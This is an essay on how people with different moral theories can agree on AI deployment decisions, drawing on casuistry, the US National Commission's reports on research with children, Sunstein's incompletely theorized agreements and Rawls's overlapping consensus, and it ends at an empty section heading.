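# Reaching agreement on AI deployment decisions without agreement on principles

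## Agreeing on decisions while disagreeing on reasons

People who disagree about the foundations of ethics often agree on what to do in a particular case. A Catholic, a utilitarian and somebody with no moral theory may all think that a landlord should not read a tenant's letters, but for different reasons. Casuistry is the main method for using this kind of agreement. A casuist starts with cases whose answers nearly everyone accepts and judges a disputed case by comparing it with them, without first asking the parties to agree on general principles. Two philosophers helped to revive the method in the 1980s after watching an American commission on medical research at work. Companies, governments and researchers now have to decide when and how to release AI systems without a shared moral theory, and casuistry may help them too.

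### The National Commission

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in 1974. Brock (1995), in *Public Moral Discourse*, attributes this in large part to well-publicised abuses of research subjects. The most notorious was the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors followed the course of syphilis in Black men in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment.

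Congress wanted to know how researchers should treat fetuses, children, prisoners, and people living in institutions for the mentally infirm. It also asked about psychosurgery (brain surgery meant to change behaviour), the boards that review research proposals, and the basic ethical principles behind research on people. The first report, on fetal research, was due four months after the members took their seats. Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, counts ten reports between 1975 and 1978.

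Congress required that exactly five of the Commission's eleven members be researchers who worked with human subjects. The other six were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Kenneth Ryan, the chairman, headed obstetrics at Harvard. David Louisell was a law professor who strongly opposed abortion. *The Belmont Report* (1978), the Commission's statement of its principles, also lists Joseph Brady, a behavioural biologist at Johns Hopkins; Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women; and Karen Lebacqz, who taught Christian ethics. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist at the University of California, San Francisco, was another commissioner, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on the staff.

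Many onlookers expected the members to talk past one another. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls a quip then going around that the country would now see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote". (He searched the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its supposed source, without finding it, and suspected that the journal's editor had said it in passing.)

By Toulmin's account, the members never divided into scientists and non-scientists, and in almost every case they came close to agreement, even on quite detailed recommendations. He says this held only while they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer and easier ones. Where they fell short of unanimity, they still knew what they disagreed about. But in Toulmin's phrase, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". When they later asked themselves which principles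 justified their recommendations, Catholics gave Catholic principles and humanists gave humanist ones.

Toulmin had told the story in the same words in "The Tyranny of Principles" (1981), which Benjamin (1995) quotes in *The Value of Consensus*. Jonsen and Toulmin told it again at the start of *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), their history of reasoning from cases. Gaffney's review of the book, *Principles, First or Last?* (1990), likewise reports that the members saw particular cases in much the same way but disagreed about principles.

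Toulmin concluded that the commissioners' certainty about their shared judgments could not have come from principles. They were surer of the judgments, for example about consent procedures for biomedical research on five-year-olds, than of the principles that supposedly supported them. He came to think that each member appealed to principles to connect a conclusion the group had already reached with that member's wider religious or philosophical commitments. He thought the public argument over abortion in the same years showed the harm in starting from principles. One side asserted an unqualified right to life and the other an unqualified right to choose, and the result was deadlock.

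Comparing hard cases with easy ones requires some easy cases. In a 2004 interview for an oral history by HHS, the US health department, Toulmin named Tuskegee as the "undoubtedly wicked" example that the commissioners could fall back on. (He misremembered the details, describing injections of cancerous material rather than untreated syphilis.) He also recalled an example of clearly acceptable research. After a young lawyer told a public hearing that any research on young children was unacceptable, commissioners said that they must find some way of "decriminalizing Piaget". Jean Piaget was a Swiss psychologist who studied how children think, largely by setting them puzzles and asking them questions. The commissioners were confident that such work was acceptable, so they took the conflict with the lawyer's principle as a reason to doubt the principle.

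This whole account comes from two participants who later built a theory on it, and Gaffney complains that readers of their book can hardly tell what happened. The Commission met in public and its staff worked from transcripts, so the account can at least be checked. Philosophers dispute whether the members relied on shared principles, since they endorsed three in *The Belmont Report*: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice.

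Gray describes conditions that would have helped almost any group to agree. The members met every month for two days, with a dinner or other social occasion on the Friday night. The same people served throughout, except for two who died. They had to face their deepest division, over abortion, immediately and against a deadline, and by the end of it they were in the habit of taking one another's views seriously. It is hard to say how much of the agreement came from comparing cases and how much from goodwill and long acquaintance.

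Discussing a particular case can also fail to produce agreement. Benjamin retells the story of a hospital ethics committee, first described by the philosopher Ruth Macklin, which had to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. The committee could not decide whether a pregnant Witness may refuse a transfusion that would save her life. After two years and numerous reversals, it gave up and described the competing principles instead, almost the opposite of what Toulmin saw. Some of the physicians thought there were two patients, the woman and the fetus, while other members thought only of the woman's right to control her body. Their disagreement about principles led them to describe the case differently, and comparing cases gives little help to people who cannot agree on how to describe them.

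### Deployment decisions

A deployment decision is a choice whether, to whom and with what restrictions to make an AI system available. In practice it is several choices at once:

- whether to release the system or withhold it;
- who gets access, which might be the public, paying customers, a few organisations that the developer has vetted, or only its own staff;
- which safeguards to add, such as training the system to refuse certain requests or watching accounts for signs of misuse;
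- which uses to permit and which to forbid in the terms of service.

These questions are similar in form to the Commission's. Congress asked the commissioners on what conditions researchers might experiment on children, not whether doing so is wrong, and a person can answer that without a theory of childhood or of the value of science. Similarly, people who will never agree on whether anyone should be building very capable AI systems may still agree that a company should withhold a particular function of a system from a particular class of users. The question for AI is whether they can reach such agreements often enough to matter, and then keep them.

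In an invented example, a company has built a system that can copy any voice from a ten-second recording. Its staff propose copying only voices whose owners have recorded their consent. A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on people's wellbeing, supports the restriction because criminals would otherwise use the system to impersonate people's relatives on the phone and ask for money, and the losses would outweigh the inconvenience to honest customers. A rights theorist supports it because people own their voices, and nobody may copy one without permission, even for a harmless joke. The company's lawyer expects lawsuits from people whose voices are used in fraud and wants the consent recordings on file. All three sign the policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized".

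Now a widow asks to have her late husband's voice cloned so that it can read to their children. He left no recorded consent. The utilitarian would make an exception, seeing comfort for the family and little risk of fraud. The rights theorist objects that the man never agreed. The lawyer wants to know who controls the estate. Their complete agreement on the policy doesn't settle how to handle this request.

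### Reasoning from cases and reasoning from principles

Casuistry and principlism are rival accounts of how the three of them should proceed. Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994) describes casuistry as starting from paradigm cases, whose conclusions are settled, and comparing their central features with those of the case at hand. For the voice company, forging a signature would be a paradigm case. Copying a man's voice to get past his bank's security check is like forgery in the respects that seem to matter, but a comedian's announced impression of a politician is not.

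Jonsen and Toulmin also claim that moral knowledge comes from recognizing typical cases of cruelty or kindness, truth-telling or lying, whose merits "even a small child 'knows at a glance'" (quoted in Spohn 1993, *The Magisterium and Morality*). On Spohn's reading, such cases ground the principles rather than merely illustrate them. Many people still associate the word casuistry with clever excuse-making, a reputation that goes back to Blaise Pascal's attack on it in the seventeenth century. The title of Jonsen and Toulmin's book refers to that history.

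A principle is a general moral norm meant to cover many cases. Principlism is the view that practical ethics should start from a small set of principles, make them more specific for each kind of case, and balance them where they conflict. Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the best-known version, which uses four principles: respect for autonomy, not causing harm, doing good, and justice. For the voice company, a principlist might begin with respect for autonomy, specify it as a rule that the company may not offer anyone's voice without recorded consent, and then ask whether the good done to the widow's children outweighs that rule.

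*A Matter of Principles?*, in the religious magazine First Things, presents principlism as a seemingly deductive method that runs from theories to principles to rules to judgments about cases. Beauchamp rejects the word "deduced". He holds that principles support particular judgments without strictly implying them, and he sees no real rivalry between principlism and casuistry. The two camps are therefore closer than the titles of their books suggest. They still disagree about whether to give up the principle or the judgment when a principle that sounds right condemns something that seems plainly acceptable, as the young lawyer's did.

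### Agreement, correctness and durability

It is easy to confuse three questions about any agreed decision: whether the parties really agree on the case, whether their answer is right, and whether the agreement will last. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Real agreement is hard to recognise because a unanimous report can come about in several ways. Benjamin distinguishes consensus, in which every member thinks the recommendation is correct, from compromise, in which members endorse something at odds with their own views because they prefer it to deadlock. His example is the British committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that had to make a recommendation on human embryo research in the 1980s. Some people thought an embryo had the moral standing of an adult, while others thought its standing was much lower and the medical benefits were very large. The majority recommended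 allowing research up to fourteen days after fertilisation and forbidding it after that. Each side got part of what it wanted, and neither had reason to consider the matter settled.

A group can also agree on wording while still disagreeing on the substance. A later American body, the President's Commission of the early 1980s, was divided over whether people have a right to health care, so it agreed to write of a "societal obligation" to provide access. The philosopher Baruch Brody, whose criticism Benjamin discusses, thought the commission would have done better to set out the competing theories of justice and ask the country to choose. But commissions can only persuade, which gives them a motive to find wording that nearly all their members can accept. Two people who worked on the President's Commission, including its chairman, said openly that it would have had no effect without near-unanimity.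 AI companies and governments that publish joint statements have a similar motive, so it helps to ask which particular decisions any such statement would change.

Agreement on an answer doesn't make it right. Brock points out how odd it would be for a commission to announce, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. A vote can settle where to build a park, but the answer to a moral question depends on the quality of the arguments. A vote of eleven to none doesn't seem different in kind. The Tuskegee syphilis study could hardly have run for forty years unless the doctors in charge agreed that it should continue.

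Gaffney presses this point against Jonsen and Toulmin. He argues that they never doubt that the Commission's consensus was correct and never explain what "correct" would mean. Toulmin's observation that the members were surer of their judgments than of their principles doesn't answer this objection, because it only describes their confidence. Benjamin argues that agreement does not make a view right, but that informed and unforced agreement in a conscientious, varied group can give it some moral weight, because the result is likely to respect every reasonable position. This seems a fair account of what the Commission's record can support. It also implies that agreement should count for less among people who share an employer or a source of money.

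The Commission is a poor guide to how long agreements last. Its members had to agree only once on each report. They had kept their ordinary jobs, and although five of them did research on people, they were not selling competing products. Their recommendations went to a government department that paid for much of the country's medical research and could attach conditions to the money. AI developers that agree on a restriction have to keep following it themselves while they compete for customers, investment and staff, and any of them might gain by breaking it.

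Under that pressure, the reasons the parties set aside start to matter again. Suppose a rival of the voice company starts selling unrestricted voice copying. The lawyer's support for the consent rule depends on what courts are likely to do, so it may last as long as lawsuits look likely. The utilitarian now has less reason to support the rule, because fraudsters can buy the same service from the rival and the restriction prevents much less harm. The rival's product doesn't affect the rights theorist's objection to using a voice without permission.

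## How casuistry moves from settled cases to new ones

Casuistry is meant to handle problems like the widow's request. Catholic theologians and confessors constantly compared new cases with settled ones in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Jerome Nadal, an early Jesuit, recommended that confessors study cases for an hour a day. But as Tallmon (2001) notes in *Casuistry*, these casuists never explained their method, so Jonsen and Toulmin had to reconstruct it.

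Jonsen and Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* defines casuistry as reasoning from paradigms and analogies to an expert opinion about whether somebody has a particular obligation and how strict it is. Casuists state that opinion as rules that are "general but not universal or invariable", since the rules hold with certainty only for typical people in typical circumstances. For instance, the rule that one should return borrowed property is certain for a borrowed book but much less certain for a borrowed knife whose owner has started making threats.

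### The steps

*The Return of Casuistry* (Keenan, 1996) works through a case that can illustrate the steps. Simon, who is 29 and has recently tested positive for HIV, applies to join a Catholic religious order that works among the public. He is otherwise healthy and seems well suited to the life. The admissions committee has to decide whether to reject him solely because of the infection, which at the time still killed most people who had it.

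1. Describe the case and its circumstances. The early casuists used a traditional list of questions, which Spohn gives in *The Magisterium and Morality*: who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means. Simon's committee needs to know when he caught the virus and how it has progressed, how much of the order's training he has already had, and whether the order has the money and people to look after him.
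2. Find a paradigm case. Keenan uses two. Religious orders routinely require candidates to have a thorough medical examination, and hardly anyone objects. On the other side, the head of a small, poor school district wants to test all applicants for teaching jobs for HIV and reject those who might drain its resources. American law and ethical opinion condemn that.
3. Arrange related cases by their distance from the paradigm. An employer who screens staff purely to save her own money is the plainest case of wrongful testing. The school official is a little further away, because the official is trying to protect a service to children. Simon's order is further still, since he wants to join a community and not just take a job.
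4. State the maxims in play. Here they are that candidates should be physically fit for the work and that religious orders should not discriminate. They are rules of thumb, and neither decides the case alone.
5. Ask which circumstances strengthen or defeat each maxim. If Simon's infection is progressing slowly and he is already well trained, the worry about his fitness loses much of its force. It gains force if the order is short of money and young members.
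6. Grade how certain the answer is. Close to a paradigm it may be certain. Further away it is at best "probable", a word that the early casuists used in an unfamiliar sense.
7. Gather several independent arguments. Against treating infection as an automatic bar, Keenan cites employment law, the American bishops' opposition to discriminatory testing, and studies in which 5 to 10 per cent of infected people showed no immune damage after fifteen years.
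8. Decide, for this case and these circumstances. The decision can then serve as a comparison for the next candidate, who may be blind or use a wheelchair.

People rarely go through these in order, because it is hard to know which circumstances to describe without a comparison in mind. Some casuists also insist on more than one paradigm. *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* (Strong, 1999) defends a version, drawn from experience in hospitals, that compares each case with two or more. This seems a real improvement, because a committee that compared Simon's case only with the routine medical examination would already be inclined to decide against him. If it also compared his case with the teachers', it would have to say which his resembles more, and why.

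Jonsen and Toulmin compare a good moral case, built from several arguments, to a rope, which can hold when one strand breaks, rather than a chain, which fails when any link breaks. The comparison applies only if the arguments are independent. Three arguments for admitting Simon that all depend on the same medical forecast will fail together if the forecast is wrong.

### What "probable" meant

Early modern casuists called an opinion probable if it was worthy of approval, either because good arguments supported it or because respected authorities held it. A numerical probability, by contrast, measures how likely something is, and the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to one. If a ship has a 0.1 chance of sinking, it has a 0.9 chance of not sinking.

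In casuistry, the probabilities of opposing opinions don't have to add up to a fixed total. When good theologians disagreed over whether a merchant may charge for insuring a cargo, "he may" and "he may not" were both probable opinions. Another theologian who joined one side strengthened that opinion without weakening the other. Similarly, doctors today may accept a colleague's choice of treatment as defensible even though many of them would have chosen differently.

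Since contradictory opinions could both be probable, casuists needed a further rule for choosing between them. Bartolomé de Medina, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, held that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. This doctrine, probabilism, was a main target of Pascal's attack. Stricter theologians told people to follow the better-supported opinion or, when in doubt, the safer one.

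A committee can record how confident it is in each answer without adopting any of these rules. If it notes that it is sure of one restriction and only leans towards another, its successors will know which to reconsider first.

### Morphology, taxonomy and kinetics

In a 1991 paper on hospital ethics, Jonsen regrouped the steps under three scientific-sounding terms.

Morphology is the study of a case's structure. Jonsen puts the conflicting maxims at the centre and the circumstances around them. To find the conflict, he has doctors ask about four topics: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life, and the wider social and economic context. Each topic leads to further questions. Under preferences, for example, doctors should ask whether the patient understands the choice and whether anyone is pressuring them.

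Tallmon describes a man with a terminal heart condition whose breathing tube distressed him so much that doctors kept him heavily sedated. An earlier attempt to take him off the ventilator had stopped his heart. His wife had to choose between prolonging his life under sedation and letting him have a few days awake with his family. She chose the few days because under sedation "he's not really living, he's just existing". Jonsen's topics show what her decision depended on. Medicine could prolong his life but not cure him, he could not speak for himself, and she had to judge what he would have wanted.

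Taxonomy means lining up the cases. Jonsen's example is the withdrawal of life support. The line starts with patients whose brains are dead, whom nobody has a duty to treat because they have died. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, then patients with diminished mental capacity. Agreement is nearly complete at the start and declines along the line. The man on the ventilator seems to belong far along it, because he could have talked to his family if the doctors had stopped the sedation.

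Jonsen used the term "kinetics" for the way a judgment about one case carries over to another, as a moving billiard ball passes its motion to the ball it hits. He also used it for the way new circumstances can turn a marginal case into a paradigm for later ones. It is the least helpful of his terms, because nothing like the laws of mechanics determines how much certainty carries over from one case to the next. To judge that, Jonsen relies on *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which here means the ability to see which details matter.

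### Research on children

The National Commission's *Research Involving Children* (1977) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole field. Researchers normally need a subject's informed consent, which young children can't give. But doctors can't learn how to care for infants by studying adults. They had to study newborns to establish how much oxygen and fluid they need, and some accepted procedures had turned out to be dangerous.

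Existing theories about research on children conflicted. The theologian Paul Ramsey thought that nobody should enter a child into research unless the child could expect to benefit. The philosophers Tristram Engelhardt and Robert Veatch allowed some research for the good of others. The report criticizes Engelhardt and Veatch for never saying how much risk is too much: "It is hard to see how an answer could be derived from their theory."

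The commissioners found it easy to approve research that asked children to do ordinary things, such as solve a puzzle or give a urine sample. The Commission drew its first boundary, "minimal risk", around such cases. It defined minimal risk as the likelihood and size of harm that healthy children normally face in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. Its examples include routine immunisation, blood samples and most questionnaires. A questionnaire could exceed minimal risk if it caused serious anxiety, or if the answers might reach someone who could use them against the child.

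It was almost as easy to approve a risky experimental treatment for a sick child who might benefit, because doctors and parents already weigh such risks in ordinary medicine. By the same comparison, the hoped-for benefit could justify the risks of the treatment and of any monitoring it required, but not those of an unrelated test that researchers added.

Most of the later debate concerned procedures that carry more than minimal risk and offer the child no benefit. Some commissioners wanted to rule them out. Others replied that a ban would stop much valuable research and might spare the subjects only a slight extra risk. The majority noted that parents already allow activities such as skiing and contact sports, where the risk is more than minimal and the benefit doubtful. They were also impressed by examples of useful tests and treatments that research at this level of risk might have produced.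 They accepted a "minor increase over minimal risk", provided that the procedure resembled what the child already went through and that the study could yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition. Many children with leukaemia, for instance, are used to spinal taps, unlike most healthy children.

The safeguards become stricter as the research moves away from the clear cases. Every study must be scientifically sound, use the safest suitable procedures, protect privacy and select its subjects fairly. Where appropriate, researchers must study animals, adults and older children before infants. The rest depends on the risk:

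| Kind of research | What the reviewers must find | Who must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than minimal risk | The study meets the general conditions | Usually one parent, and the child from about the age of seven |
| More than minimal risk, possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | The same, but parents may override the child's objection if the benefit is important and available only through research |
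| Minor increase over minimal risk, no direct benefit | The procedure resembles the child's existing experience, and the knowledge is vital for understanding or treating the child's condition | Normally both parents, and the child from about seven |
| Research that a local review board can't approve under the rows above | The study addresses a serious problem in children's health or welfare | Parents and child as in the row above, plus a national ethics board and the head of the responsible department, after public comment |

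The commissioners adopted all of this unanimously except the rule on minor increases, which passed by nine votes to two. Robert Cooke, a physician who ran a medical college, objected that there were no traditional guidelines for judging what counts as "minor" and that the Commission had given no examples. He expected different review boards to draw the line in different places. This is a good objection by casuistry's standards, because the Commission had explained minimal risk with a long list of examples but gave the boards nothing to compare their cases with when judging a minor increase.

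Robert Turtle, a lawyer, rejected the comparison. The majority thought that a procedure was easier to justify if it was much like those a sick child already knew. Turtle thought that sick children, already burdened by illness, needed more protection than healthy children. He pointed out that healthy children ski too, so the argument from skiing gave no reason to treat the two groups differently. He also warned that parents under strain, and children who depend on their doctors, may find it hard to refuse.

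Ryan, the chairman, replied that the rule covered only research into the subjects' own disorders, which nobody could carry out on healthy children. That largely answers Turtle's fear that researchers would shift risks from healthy children to sick ones, but it doesn't show that a sick child may be asked to bear more risk for others. The majority and Turtle considered the same children and procedures but disagreed about whether a child's illness counted for or against allowing the added risk. Comparing more cases would not necessarily have settled that disagreement.

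The report combines casuistry with appeals to principles, so a principlist can fairly claim it too. Beauchamp, who later co-wrote the four principles, was on the staff. Two groups of commissioners, with Ryan and Louisell in both, explained their recommendations in separate statements built around beneficence, respect for persons and justice. Jonsen signed a statement that calls these three principles "the necessary and sufficient conditions" for ethical research on children. But Turtle also appealed to beneficence and justice, and those principles don't determine where minimal risk ends. The commissioners based that boundary on the risks of check-ups and everyday childhood.

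### Deduction and intuition

In 1237 Pope Gregory IX issued a decree that theologians long understood as forbidding maritime insurance. By deduction from the decree, any contract that insured a voyage was forbidden. By the early sixteenth century, European merchants were trading across oceans and were unwilling to do without insurance. They asked scholars at the University of Paris, including John Mair, to reexamine the decree. On Keenan's account, the scholars compared an insurer who guarantees the value of a cargo with a ship's captain who undertakes to deliver it, an arrangement everyone accepted. They found no difference that mattered and concluded, as the merchants wanted, that insurance was not usury.

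Deduction has the advantage over casuistry that anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, while two careful people can compare the same cases and disagree, as Ryan and Turtle did. But a deduction is only as good as its principle, and the people who wrote the principle may never have imagined the case. A casuist in Jonsen and Toulmin's sense must also do more than discuss cases. From the eighteenth century to the 1960s, theologians who wrote Catholic moral manuals mostly applied fixed principles to cases, which Keenan calls "geometric" casuistry. Even they went back to comparing cases when they met new problems such as organ transplants.

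Casuists recognise a paradigm by how the case seems to them, much as someone relying on one-off intuition would, but they must then treat later cases consistently with it. If a review board approves a blood test on healthy children in March and refuses a similar one in April, it must name a relevant difference, as a court must when it distinguishes a precedent. Tallmon credits taxonomy with keeping casuistry from lapsing into "mere situationism", in which people judge every situation separately.

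### When the facts or the paradigm are missing

Casuists need the parties to share a description of the facts and accept a paradigm. They can't settle a case without enough facts. Keenan leaves Simon's case undecided because the committee doesn't yet have his clinical history or a clear view of what the order can afford. The committee has still learned from the comparison that it may not reject him automatically, and which facts it needs to collect.

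The Commission did something similar with an imagined epidemic that researchers might be able to stop only by testing a vaccine on children, at considerable risk to them. One group of commissioners explained that they had declined to say whether the testing would be right because they wanted people to argue about an actual emergency, with its real consequences in view. Their recommendation specifies who should decide and, in the most extreme cases, delays the research until Congress has had a chance to act.

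A missing paradigm is harder to make up for. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that practical wisdom requires a view of the goods at stake as well as attention to detail, so people who disagree about those goods are unlikely to reach consensus by studying cases. This seems right about the hospital committee that could not agree whether a pregnant Jehovah's Witness was one patient or two, but it is too strong as a general claim. The commissioners held different religious and philosophical views, but they all cared about children's health and safety, and that was enough for them to agree on nine of their ten recommendations.

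The parties may also start from different paradigms. Keenan admits that whoever chooses the paradigms steers the discussion, but answers that modern casuists at least choose them openly, so others can object. At the voice company, the rights theorist might compare the widow's request to forging a dead man's signature, and the utilitarian might compare it to playing the children his old phone messages. After considering both comparisons, they can see that much depends on what the husband would have wanted. If he spent his last weeks recording bedtime stories, the rights theorist has a reason to give way. If he left a letter saying that he hated the idea, the utilitarian may reconsider. If the widow finds neither, the staff will probably still disagree, and the company will have to decide what to do when a dead man's wishes are unknown.

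## Why different values can support the same decision

The voice company's staff signed one policy for three different reasons. This is possible because different premises can lead to the same conclusion. It is less clear how much the signatories must share for their agreement to be worth having. Some think they need only agree on the decision. Others think they must also share political principles, or that each must have a good reason of their own.

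### Incompletely theorized agreements

Cass Sunstein based his account of such agreements, which he calls "incompletely theorized", on the courts. Appeal judges usually sit in panels and have to decide cases together, although they disagree about liberty, equality and much else. According to *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), they agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, and they offer no more theory than the case needs. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

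In one of his examples from outside the courts, some supporters of a law protecting endangered species think that people have duties to nature. Others want stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can still give the same reason for stopping a builder from draining a pond, which is that the last frogs of their kind breed there. They disagree only about why the frogs matter.

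Sunstein's 1994 lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with a much older version of the idea, from John Stuart Mill. Though Mill was a utilitarian, he thought happiness was too complex and indefinite a goal to pursue directly. He wrote that people pursue it through secondary ends, and that thinking people agree about those ends far more than their quarrels over the great questions suggest. Sunstein believes such agreements matter well beyond the law, especially in democratic discussion.

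People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about the particulars. Sunstein (2007) considers both kinds of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*. The drafters of a constitution can all vote for freedom of speech while disagreeing about whether it protects pornography, and they might never finish if they had to settle that first. People who later live under the constitution depend more on agreements about particular doctrines and practices.

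An agreement on an abstraction gives people much less guidance than an agreement on a practice. The President's Commission agreed on the phrase "societal obligation" in its report on health care, but nobody could work out from that phrase which treatments the government should pay for. An engineer can follow the voice company's consent rule because it is an agreement on a practice.

Sunstein gives several reasons for leaving the theory out. One is respect, since a court that rejects a believer's claim on narrow grounds doesn't have to tell her that her religion is mistaken. Judges are also short of time, and few of them have any training in philosophy. A theory of free speech that covered everything from advertising to election spending would take years to work out and would probably contain mistakes. Finally, judges who decide only the case in front of them can learn from the next one, instead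 of having to follow a complete theory into situations they did not foresee.

These reasons make the National Commission's silence about foundations look sensible as well as convenient. The last reason applies especially to AI, because a developer that writes a general theory of acceptable voice copying this year may find that the technology has changed by next year.

Sunstein accepts that judges sometimes need theory. Narrow reasons may not settle a case, or two lines of decisions, each sensible by itself, may conflict, and judges then need a more general principle. Sunstein calls this move "conceptual ascent". Judges may also need theory when a settled practice is unjust. For more than half a century, American precedents allowed states to segregate Black people, and a judge who reasoned only by analogy from those precedents would have continued to allow it. Sunstein expects large moral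 arguments to come more often from citizens and legislators than from courts.

His advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because people who avoid discussing their reasons may not notice when they need to discuss them. The voice company's staff didn't learn that their reasons supported different decisions until the widow wrote to them. If they had discussed their reasons earlier, they might have foreseen a request like hers, but they might also have failed to agree on the consent rule.

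### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

The political philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), starts from what he calls the fact of pluralism. People in a free society will always hold incompatible views about the meaning and purpose of life, and a government could make them all accept one view only by oppressing them. They therefore need principles for their main institutions that don't depend on any single religion or philosophy. Rawls looks for these principles in ideas already familiar in democracies, such as that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens.

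An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral views all support the same principles for reasons found in their own views. In Rawls's model case, the first group's religious faith teaches toleration. The second group accepts the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill. The third has no wider theory, but thinks that the political values at stake normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that the three groups can derive from different axioms.

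Sunstein and Rawls both let people leave the foundations of their views unstated, but only Rawls requires them to share moral principles. He thinks citizens also need common rules for weighing evidence and deciding whether an institution satisfies those principles, and he calls agreement on principles "worthless" without such rules. This seems right, and it also applies to less ambitious agreements. Two companies that promise to withhold dangerous models have agreed on little if they accept different tests of danger.

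Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, such as a treaty between two hostile states. Sensible negotiators make sure that neither state would gain by breaking the treaty and that both know this. Each state then complies out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each would still pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed.

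He tells the two apart by asking whether the parties would keep supporting the agreement if their relative power changed, even if one of them became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. The groups in his model case would keep supporting toleration even if they were in charge, because each thinks it is right.

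The test applies to each party separately. If the voice company became powerful enough to have lawsuits against it banned, its lawyer would have no reason to keep the consent rule, but the rights theorist still would. The policy is a modus vivendi for the lawyer and a moral commitment for the theorist, but nobody could tell that from their signatures.

Rawls doubts that utilitarians would always support basic liberties, because restricting some people's liberty might sometimes increase total welfare. But he hopes they can support liberties as a means to the greatest welfare in the long run. The voice company's utilitarian is in a similar position, because their support for the consent rule is sincere but depends on the facts about fraud.

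Rawls may overstate how stable moral agreement is. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* argues that an overlapping consensus can't secure the lasting moral support he expects from it. Rawls says the consensus survives shifts in power as long as the parties do not revise their views, but people do revise their views, and a group that has just gained power has a motive to do so.

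He may also understate what self-interest can achieve. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* responds to him with formal models of democracies that citizens sustain out of self-interest. In the political scientist Adam Przeworski's version, parties that lose elections accept defeat when they expect to do better by competing again than by rebelling. Suppose a losing party has a 40 per cent chance of winning the next election, while a coup would have a 30 per cent chance of success and would land its leaders in prison if it failed. Unless the leaders are very impatient, they will wait for the election. They may rebel instead if the army changes sides and a coup becomes almost certain to succeed.

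The example shows that self-interest can sustain an agreement through ordinary changes of fortune, so Rawls's phrase "happenstance and a balance of relative forces" somewhat understates how stable such an agreement can be. But the example also supports his test, because a party that becomes strong enough to ignore the others loses its incentive to keep the agreement.

Rawls designed the idea of an overlapping consensus for the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy, whose citizens have grown up with some loyalty to democratic values. He didn't present it as explaining agreements between companies or between governments with very different political systems. Anyone who applies it to AI developers has to show that the developers share principles of the relevant kind, not just the same words.

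### Convergence

The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier require less common ground than Rawls does in their work on public reason, the question of which reasons can justify a law to people with different values. Many followers of Rawls hold that citizens must justify at least the most important laws by reasons that others could share. On Gaus and Vallier's "convergence" view, a law needs no shared reason as long as each person has a sufficient reason of their own to accept it. A Muslim may support a ban on extortionate loans because the Quran forbids usury, while an economist supports it because desperate borrowers make poor bargains. Both can state these reasons openly, whereas Sunstein's judges would leave their deeper reasons out.

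On this view, citizens can accept a law for different reasons, but each must have sufficient reason to accept it. If some have sufficient reason to reject it, nobody can justify it to them by pointing out that everyone else has a reason to accept it. This comes close to giving each citizen a veto. Gaus softens this by asking people to compare a proposed law with having no law on the subject. A rights theorist who thinks a consent rule is too weak may still prefer it to letting anyone copy any voice. How much people can agree on depends on how bad they think it would be to have no rule, and people who would be content without one can demand more before agreeing.

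Jonathan Quong, another philosopher, objects that convergence encourages insincerity, because an atheist who considers a believer's reasons worthless can't honestly tell the believer that those reasons justify the law. A defender of convergence can reply that what a person has reason to do depends partly on what that person already reasonably believes, so the atheist can honestly say that the law makes sense for the believer. This reply is fairly convincing when the believer has worked out the reasons himself, but less so when a company's lobbyists prepare a religious argument for one audience and an economic one for another, and believe neither.

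### The UNESCO inquiry

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told a well-known story about agreement without shared foundations. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, its cultural organisation, UNESCO, sent thinkers in many countries a questionnaire about the basis of such rights. In his introduction to the published replies, Maritain recalled a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights "but on condition that no one asks us why".

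This sounds much like Toulmin's report that the commissioners could not agree on why they agreed. But Maritain's ideologues had agreed on a list of general rights, not on what to do in particular cases. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The governments that voted for freedom of expression later disagreed widely about whom they might censor or imprison.

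Maritain later wrote that liberals, communists and others might draw up identical lists of rights, but would not "play that instrument in the same way". His example therefore supports Sunstein's point about constitutions, that people can agree on an abstraction and leave its meaning for later. It doesn't support the casuists' claim that people agree more readily about cases, since the signatories, if anything, found the general statements easier to agree on than the particulars. It is also weak evidence that philosophers can bring governments together, because the Declaration's drafters made little use of UNESCO's survey.

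### Cooperation between cultures on AI

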